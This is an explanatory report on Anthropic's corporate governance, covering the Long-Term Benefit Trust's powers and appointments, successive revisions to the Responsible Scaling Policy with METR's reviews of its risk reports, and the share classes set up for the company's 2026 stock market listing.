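The trustees' instructions are also looser than those of OpenAI's directors, who must ignore profit on matters of safety. The trust's purpose is to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance required of any public benefit corporation. That never requires the trustees to ignore profit, and Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees could always put profit first.

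### What the trustees can learn, and when

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense that far outweighs the benefit to the trust. These exceptions look sensible, but how much they limit the trustees depends heavily on who settles disagreements about them. Morley and colleagues do not say who decides at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI the Foundation's board decides what it reasonably needs.

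Anthropic must also give the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions, such as the transfer of shares carrying half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, adds the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to the list. According to Fried and Reiter, the list does not include a change to the company's stated public benefit. OpenAI must give California's attorney general much longer notice, 21 days. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. Fried and Reiter found no such veto, so the trustees would have to use the five days to persuade their directors to stop the deal, or replace those directors.

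Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Each trustee serves one year at a time. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as accountability, because the other trustees must regularly decide whether each one deserves to stay. But a trustee who keeps demanding information that management would rather not give could also lose her seat within a year, without anyone having to dismiss her.

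### Three ways to change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on it. The trustees and the directors could also agree on it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees. Anthropic calls this termination power a "failsafe".

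Anthropic said that the required majority would grow over time, but not how large it had to be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that monitored AI companies, ordered the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and published the figures in June 2024 in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To amend the parts of the certificate that protect the trust, stockholders needed either a specified share of all votes or a win in separate votes by each of three groups. The trust's own shares did not count.

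| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 75% | 85% |
| *or all three of these:* | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | more than 50% | 75% |
| Preferred stock from the first funding round | more than 50% | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | more than 50% | 75% |

If there were 1,000 votes, holders of 251 could save the trust under the 75% rule, and holders of 151 could save it under the 85% rule. The founders have a veto in the group votes. The seven of them appear to own similar amounts, so since November 2025 any two have been able to defeat the change by voting to keep the trust. The first-round investors, who included Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, could also block it.

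The founders may have been able to block the 85% route too. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or a little under 14% together. Their share of the votes was probably larger, because Google and Amazon, two of the biggest investors, hold stock without votes. If the founders owned 13% of the company and a quarter of all its stock carried no vote, they would have had about 17% of the votes.

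So investors would have found it very hard to remove the trust against the founders' wishes, and much easier with their help. This is awkward because the trust relies most for its protection on the founders, who run the company and are the people it is most likely to have to restrain.

Amending these parts of the certificate also required the votes of 75% of the board, or six of seven directors, including at least three of the trust's four. This rule alone would have protected the trust almost completely, but stockholders might have been able to avoid it by amending the trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' own rules. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement and the certificate used the same amendment process, but the public could not check this. Fried and Reiter still called the required majority "unspecified" in 2026. That October, loops went through the latest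 certificate, found no way for other stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that the termination power must be in the trust agreement.

### Powerless, or safely limited?

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticized the termination power before he had seen the certificate. He argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that stockholders might never need to use their power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid provoking them. He also worried that a few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, could reach the required majority alone.

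Some of Stein-Perlman's readers thought "powerless" was far too strong. One would have used the word only if a simple majority of stockholders could easily overrule the trust, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another replied that OpenAI's board had also had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and that this power had been of little use. After reading the certificate and trying to work out who owned what, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable", but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

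The trust's designers also worried that the trustees might turn out to be foolish or the design seriously flawed, so they wanted somebody to be able to correct the problem without the trustees' permission. Nobody had tried this arrangement before, and Anthropic wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". The rising threshold was meant to make such corrections harder as experience accumulated and the technology became more dangerous.

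Fried and Reiter think the termination power will help mainly by deterring trustees and their directors from acting as the guardians did at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They doubt that investors would remove the trust while humanity was really in danger, because they think most investors would not want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. They expect investors to use the power mainly against directors who are widely seen as unreasonable.

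This assumes that investors can tell when the danger is real. A good guardian may have to act early, when the evidence is ambiguous, which can look unreasonable to an investor. OpenAI's employees saw no danger in November 2023, and the directors could not show them one. Hart and Zingales's model gives some support to Fried and Reiter here, because its stockholders follow their conscience when they vote together. But in practice fund managers cast many of those votes, and they may feel bound to maximise returns.

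Trustees can elect cautious directors year after year, and no investor is likely to assemble 85% of the votes to remove the trust over that, so "powerless" is the wrong word for most of what the trust does. The objection is much stronger in an open confrontation. At OpenAI, the staff, the investors and most of the executives ended up united against the board. If the same groups united against the trust at Anthropic, they could lawfully remove it, an option the OpenAI board's opponents did not have.

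Anthropic has had no public crisis of this kind. Fried and Reiter are confident that the termination power makes one less likely, but they admit they do not know why the company has avoided one so far. Other possible reasons are its youth, its leaders and the trustees' limited powers. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, so three years without one are weak evidence for any of these explanations.

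### Three years of secrecy

For most of the trust's life, outsiders could read only some of its rules. Anyone could buy the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, but Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, the investors' rights agreement or the voting agreement among its stockholders. Until an amendment in September 2026, the certificate allowed the investors' rights agreement to list decisions that needed the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. The trust's majority always fell just short of that threshold, since four directors of seven are 57% and three of five are 60%. If the unpublished list included dismissing the chief executive, the trust's directors could not have done so alone. Even after the amendment, loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some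 powers.

Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret because its terms were weak. One of his readers suggested that the terms might instead be strong enough to worry investors after what had happened at OpenAI. Either way, Anthropic used the trust to reassure the public without letting people verify its most important terms.

That changed on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the investors' rights agreement among the 33 documents attached to the filing. It also lists an agreement among the founders and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. Loops had wanted to see the voting agreement because the certificate implies that the trust is a party to it, and it might oblige the trust to elect particular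 directors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic also announced new classes of stock for founders and employees, which change who can overrule the trust once the company is listed.

### Appointments, delays and vacancies

The trustees have made few public decisions apart from appointments, so these are the best evidence of how they use their power.

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
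|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | |
| May 2024 | | Anthropic announces the trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | | The trust gains the right to a second seat |
| November 2024 | | The trust gains the right to a majority |
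| By January 2026 | Richard Fontaine has joined | The trust has elected Reed Hastings |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell joins |
| By April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan has joined |
| May 2026 | | Kreps resigns |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; one seat is vacant | Kreps's seat is still vacant on 7 October |

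The trust was slow from the start. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's election until May 2024. An Anthropic employee has since argued that the trust had a right to appoint a director but no deadline, and that it is better to spend a few months finding the right person. That is a fair defence of the first delay, but the trust took much longer to use its power to elect a majority of the board.

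How long the trust went without a majority depends on who elected which directors, and the sources disagree. According to loops, common stockholders elected both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the trust elected Liddell. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination. If this is right, the trust's directors cannot have formed a majority before February 2026, at least 15 months after the trust gained the right to one. Fried and Reiter instead list Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's four directors and Liddell as a choice of the common stockholders. If they are right, the trust may have had its majority sooner, but only by giving one of its seats to a founder who helps run the company.

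The trust has also been short of trustees. Judging by the announcements, it has not had all five since December 2023, and several times it has had only three. With three, two trustees can outvote the third on every appointment, and if one leaves, the remaining two choose the successors.

The trust's design does not address trustees leaving for jobs at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Cuéllar left seven months after joining the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee. But the rule that trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic does less to keep them independent if they can expect a senior job there. A waiting period of a year or two between the two roles would remove most of the concern.

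### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

The kind of person who becomes a trustee has also changed. Christiano was one of the best-known researchers on how to keep AI under human control. Matheny ran RAND, a research institute that works on security policy. Robinson came from the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on AI risk, and Bahl and Shah ran global health organisations.

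By late October 2026 only Shah remained. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Christiano sits on the OpenAI committee that can stop a release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The directors it has chosen also look better qualified for governance than for AI safety. Kreps and Hastings built technology companies. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, then deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, according to Anthropic (2026). Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, has at least spent years in an industry that must test its products for harm before selling them.

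Shah has defended these choices. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a factor in competition between nations and that the trust needed people who understood this, according to Anthropic (2026). When Bernanke joined, Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" as chairman during the financial crisis, and told Anthropic that the trust looked for this standard.

OpenAI's crisis gives his argument some support. Sutskever and Toner both knew AI well and still mishandled the dismissal. A former central banker would probably have gathered the documents, secured the successor's support and prepared a public explanation first. The trust also chooses directors and leaves technical decisions to others, so a good judge of people may be more useful to it than a good engineer.

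But this kind of experience helps most after somebody has noticed a problem. According to an Anthropic employee, the trustees receive the company's reports on a new model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. A reader without technical knowledge can understand such a report and still not notice that the company failed to run a test it should have. Outside experts could help, and the trustees might be able to pay for them by using their right to request resources. A safety researcher employed by the trust would be even better, because Anthropic could not dismiss them.

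The strongest form of the complaint is therefore that the trust had no safety specialist at all. Filling the trust with safety specialists would be a mistake, but one of its five seats was vacant in late October, so the trustees could have added one specialist without replacing anyone.

The public has little evidence by which to judge the trustees. They wrote a closing commentary of at most two pages for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The company plans to publish a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular opportunity to criticize it, although the company's own report is a poor place for criticism.

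### Three against three

The vacancy on the board mattered more, because it ended the trust's majority. By loops's count in early October 2026, common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

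Suppose the trust's three directors wanted to delay a new model by two months for more tests, and the other three, including chief executive Dario Amodei, wanted to release it. Under the certificate, the chief executive gets an additional vote in a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei would use that vote to break the tie, and Anthropic would release the model. If the trust had a fourth director who also wanted the delay, its side would win by four votes to three.

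If Fried and Reiter are right about who elected each director, the board is still split three to three, but one of the trust's three directors is Daniela Amodei. She works for the chief executive and is his sister, so she is unlikely to vote against him on a matter he cares about.

The trustees could have solved this problem at any time, because nobody else has to approve their choice of director. Boards sometimes leave a seat open while a good candidate sells shares or finishes another job. Trustees with a reserve list could fill the seat quickly in an emergency, but only if they knew the emergency was coming. The chief executive can call a vote that the trustees don't hear about until the next day, and they may not recognize a disagreement about one model as an emergency until it is over.

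### Replacing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it chooses can if they have a majority. In October 2026 the trustees would have had to fill the vacant seat and then get all four of their directors to agree. Amodei could not break a tie about his own job, because of his conflict of interest, but a tied vote would normally still leave him in place. The trustees can apparently remove a director who refuses, at any time and without giving a reason, although Fried and Reiter caution that the trust agreement might limit this. Four votes would be enough to dismiss Amodei and name a successor, unless another agreement required more. He would remain a director, since common stockholders elected him.

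Israel, Anthropic's lawyer, has suggested that the directors' duties to stockholders would probably rule this out, but the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation is loose enough to allow it. A court would be unlikely to rule against a careful board that dismissed a chief executive for misleading it about safety.

The company's own staff would be a greater threat to any attempt to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Employees hold equity, many joined because they trusted the founders, and any rival would hire them. Google and Amazon both develop AI models and supply Anthropic's computing power, so either could offer jobs to all of them, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's staff. Amodei could weaken this threat by promising in advance not to fight a dismissal and by asking employees not to fight it for him. The promise would be hard to enforce, but the embarrassment of breaking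 it would give him a reason to keep it.

Investors could try to use the termination power. They would probably need the founders' support, and founders whose leader had just lost his job might agree. Investors could also refuse to provide more money, though this threat would take time to work. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, against commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The company could operate for a while without new investors, but its cash would not cover those commitments.

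The suppliers' contracts put pressure on the board even when nobody makes a threat. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, Rijo reports, and Amazon's money also arrives in stages as Anthropic meets certain conditions. Broadcom, which leases chips to the company, accepts up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of rent. Anthropic has blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders cannot tell how easily it could miss them. But if the board dismissed the chief executive and the company then lost some staff and delayed its next model, it would probably miss some of these targets. It would then have less money for chips when it most needed to show that it could go on without him.

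## Anthropic's changes to its safety policy: a test of internal oversight

Anthropic's directors and trustees have had eight chances to restrain the company since 2023, one each time it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sets out the safeguards that Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. Because the policy is voluntary, the company can change an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it, and only the directors and trustees can refuse the change.

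### From a promise to a set of goals

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More dangerous models needed a higher level, with its own controls. The policy implied that if Anthropic's models improved faster than it could put the controls in place, the company would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. In October 2024 the company restated this as a commitment covering both training and release.

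Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the rewrite and smaller changes before and after it.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the next level (March 2025) | "define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models" | "reconsidering the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever we upgrade our safeguards" |
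| Thieves whom ASL-3 security need not stop (May 2025) | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Models whose safeguards fall short (February 2026) | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
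| AI that speeds up AI research (March 2025 and July 2026 versions) | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" |
| Staff who see unredacted risk reports (July 2026) | "all regular-clearance Anthropic staff" | "at least 200 Anthropic employees" |

Until March 2025, Anthropic's safety policy required it to decide how it would test for the next level of danger before it built models at the current level. Anthropic dropped the rule, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. That is probably true, but the rule had made the company define "too dangerous" before it had a product that the definition could stop it from selling.

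The May 2025 change concerned employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) were more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model.

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks every developer should do. It sets its own targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers.

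Anthropic still promises in its policy to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot yet match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic says it fears.

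In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already criticised this kind of language. It scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing. Anthropic's policy before the rewrite still scored highest, at 34%, against a median of 18%.

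### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason for the changes is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. Suppose Anthropic has a quarter of the market, and its models do one unit of harm for each percentage point of use, while its rivals' less careful models do two. Total harm is 25 + 150, or 175 units. If Anthropic pauses and its customers move to the rivals, the total rises to 200. The pause would reduce total harm only if it also made the rivals careful enough to bring their harm below 1.75 units per point.

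The argument's weakness is that nobody knows these numbers for real companies. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the argument to justify continuing, and most developers probably believe this. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time". A promise that requires sacrifice can also influence governments and rivals in ways a recommendation cannot.

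Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule early is at least more honest than claiming an exception during an emergency. But the company also withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would cause the harm the company feared.

The company's critics also got something in return. In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) promised new measures to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making", and the risk reports have partly delivered this. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but by August he was writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was voluntarily revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

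### Who had to agree

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, propose each change. The board must approve it, in consultation with the trust. This arrangement dates from 2023, so the board could have rejected any of the eight revisions, while the trust could only advise on them.

| Revision | Main changes to oversight or commitments |
|---|---|
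| October 2024 | The board no longer approves the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops the promise to define the next level's tests early |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more kinds of insider |
| February 2026 | Recommendations for the industry replace the general promise not to proceed without safeguards |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic redefines the AI research threshold and mentions pausing in other cases |
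| 29 April 2026 | The trust may demand outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the AI research threshold again; fewer staff see the full risk reports |

The trust also has influence through the directors it elects. By one count, though, it was so slow to appoint them that they did not make up a majority of the board until February 2026, the month Anthropic rewrote its safety policy.

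Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for most changes, some of them detailed. According to the changelog, for example, the board stopped approving tests in advance because the most accurate tests change too often. But it records no votes, no dissents, and no advice from the trust. The policy requires consultation, but outsiders do not know how long the trustees had to review the draft of the February rewrite, or whether their comments led to any changes.

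### Going ahead when the safeguards fall short

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can do most of the work of AI research, but the company cannot yet stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. The 2025 policy required further safeguards for AI that could dramatically speed up AI development, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such models without them. Under the current policy, staff assess the danger in a risk report and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

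Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats this requirement as an extra commitment for special cases. If the company also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

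This is the closest the trustees come to the veto that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has over releases. But whether it applies depends on which argument the executives use, not on how dangerous the model is. If they decide that the model's benefits outweigh its risks, without relying much on what rivals are doing, they need nobody else's approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether marginal risk played a major role.

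The approval may also come after a model's release, because risk reports cover models already in use and Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release. The policy does not specify what would happen to a released model if the trust refused to approve the report. Because the requirement is part of the RSP, the board would only have to consult the trust before removing it.

There is no sign that the trust has ever had to use this power. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the personal blog ai.rud.is, noted that Anthropic rated none of the report's four risk categories above "low". When executives rate a risk as low, they have little need to excuse it by pointing to their competitors.

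The trust's other powers are easier to use. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review, public or private, of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the outside reviewers it selects under the policy. These powers partly make up for the lack of a safety specialist among the trustees, who can now have an expert check a report they could not properly check themselves.

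### What the overseers can find out

The board and the trust learn about Anthropic's models mainly from risk reports and briefings that the company prepares. The policy gives them some protection against a one-sided account. They receive the internal criticism along with each report, and at least 200 employees see the full text and could object. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The board hears about reported breaches every quarter, but the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the trust about them.

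None of this helps when the company doesn't know about a problem. The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic had to revise its earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so its overseers had presumably relied on one that was too low.

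METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, also found weaknesses in the reasoning behind the February report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

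METR found a different problem in August's report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress meets the policy's threshold if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it and the trend points to further acceleration. Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

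METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The RSP measures progress by combining growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold increase, so a year at twice that pace would bring an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase, and a year at 1.97 times the pace would bring about a 76-fold increase. "Less than 2" was therefore true of the estimate but gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was to 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

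METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. So METR did not catch Anthropic hiding a crossing that everyone at the company knew about.

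Still, the policy entitles the board and the trust to see both the risk report and the internal criticism of it. If they received the unredacted version, they could have seen that it expressed more doubt than the version the public would read. They may have missed the difference, thought it unimportant, or objected and been overruled. METR's correction appeared on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the report.

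METR could see far more than the public, but could not publish all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

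The terms for reviewers also vary. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report, on misaligned AI, Anthropic had the right to block publication altogether. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they saw only the internal report, and they expected better access in future.

### The threshold Anthropic expected to meet

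Anthropic's account of the threshold changed quickly that autumn. In its stock market filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

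Anthropic based the determination on what it expected, not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this because its threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Expectations are a sensible basis for a warning, since test results lag behind the research that produces them. But they are hard for outsiders to check, and Zinner points out that the filing gave neither the size nor the date of the expected acceleration. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

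Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She also thinks doubling overall progress is more dramatic than it sounds, because research also needs computing power, which has not grown to match. She roughly estimates that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive.

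Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. At this point, the company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Under the 2025 policy, "dramatic acceleration" triggered required safeguards, and Anthropic still promised not to proceed without them. It has since redefined the threshold, so nobody can be certain that it would have crossed the old one, but nine months after dropping the promise it reached the kind of situation the promise was meant to cover.

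It is also unclear whether the determination triggers the policy's stricter rules on outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model. But the day before the filing, it published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. If so, Anthropic can announce that it has met the threshold while none of its current models counts as highly capable.

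### Justified change, drift, or no way to tell

A defender of the overseers can point out that Anthropic published reasons for its revisions, and that several of them added to its obligations. The company now has to disclose when it redacts a risk report, and the trust has had new powers since April. METR, which has been willing to criticise the company, twice agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A conscientious director could have accepted the argument about careless rivals and voted for the February rewrite.

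The case for drift rests on the sequence of changes. Anthropic removed an early-warning rule in March 2025 and narrowed its security standard in May. It gave up its promise to hold back in February 2026, and in July it redefined the threshold for AI research, a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. Anthropic explained that AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes should not count, because they would not set off the runaway improvement the threshold is meant to detect. Each change had a respectable reason, but overseers are supposed to notice where the changes lead when taken together. The company also had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. In Mowshowitz's reading, its listing documents describe using AI to build better AI as central to its business and warn that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

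Anthropic made the February rewrite in a single decision, which it announced and defended, so the rewrite was not drift in the strict sense. Drift better describes the smaller revisions, and perhaps the change of outlook that made the rewrite seem reasonable to people who had once promised the opposite.

The public record shows what happened to the promise but not how the overseers behaved. A board that examined every change closely would have left the same record as one that approved whatever it received. For example, the trust gained new powers in April 2026, two months after the rewrite. The trustees may have demanded them as a condition of accepting the rewrite, which would be the best evidence so far that the trust can influence the company. But the executives may instead have offered them unprompted, which would be evidence only of the executives' goodwill.

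Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the board's vote on each revision, any dissents and the trust's written advice. If the trustees opposed the rewrite and the board adopted it anyway, the weakness would be that the trust has only a right to be consulted. Unanimous support with careful reasons would favour the defenders, especially if the directors had considered a smaller change, such as keeping the promise but letting the trust grant exceptions. If the directors approved the rewrite within a day, without asking for an outside opinion, that would favour the critics.

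Votes and advice on a published policy contain few trade secrets, so the usual reason for redacting them rarely applies. When it does, the outside firm that checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures could report when the trustees received each draft, what they recommended and whether the board followed their advice. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, could state whether the trust has ever demanded an outside review and whether the board or the trust took part in deciding that the company had met its threshold.

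## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing: who can now overrule whom

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, nine days after the company said it had met its threshold for AI research. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). From its share sale and a private sale at the same time, the company raised about $117 billion after fees and expenses, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

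Investors who bought shares in the listing got a claim on Anthropic's future profits but almost no power over the company. Anthropic had rearranged its stock so that the founders, who previously held perhaps a sixth of the votes, would control just over half. The trust kept its right to elect most of the directors. Employees gained a vote on a few matters, which may include the future of the trust.

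### Five classes of stock

Two days before trading began, Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The company has five classes of stock, and only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
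| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Stein-Perlman had worried that Amazon and Google might be able to end the trust together. Class N settles that worry because their shares in it have no vote. Rijo reports that Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Lichtenberg reports in the Fortune article discussed below that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also received roughly a twentieth of the company in Class N stock. This holding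 was worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but it gives the fund no say in how Anthropic behaves.

### How one share keeps 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's founders hold a single share whose number of votes rises automatically. Founders who want to keep control of a listed company usually hold shares with a fixed number of extra votes, so their control weakens as the company issues more stock.

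The Class F share carries 501/499 times as many votes as there are Class A shares, so it keeps 50.1% of the total however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Suppose there are 499 million Class A shares, with one vote each. The Class F share then carries 501 million votes. If Anthropic issues another 499 million Class A shares, the public has 998 million votes and the Class F share has 1,002 million, which is still 50.1%. If the Class F share had a fixed 501 million votes instead, the founders would fall to about a third of the total.

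The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If together they owned a tenth of the Class A shares, they would have about 55% of the general vote. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

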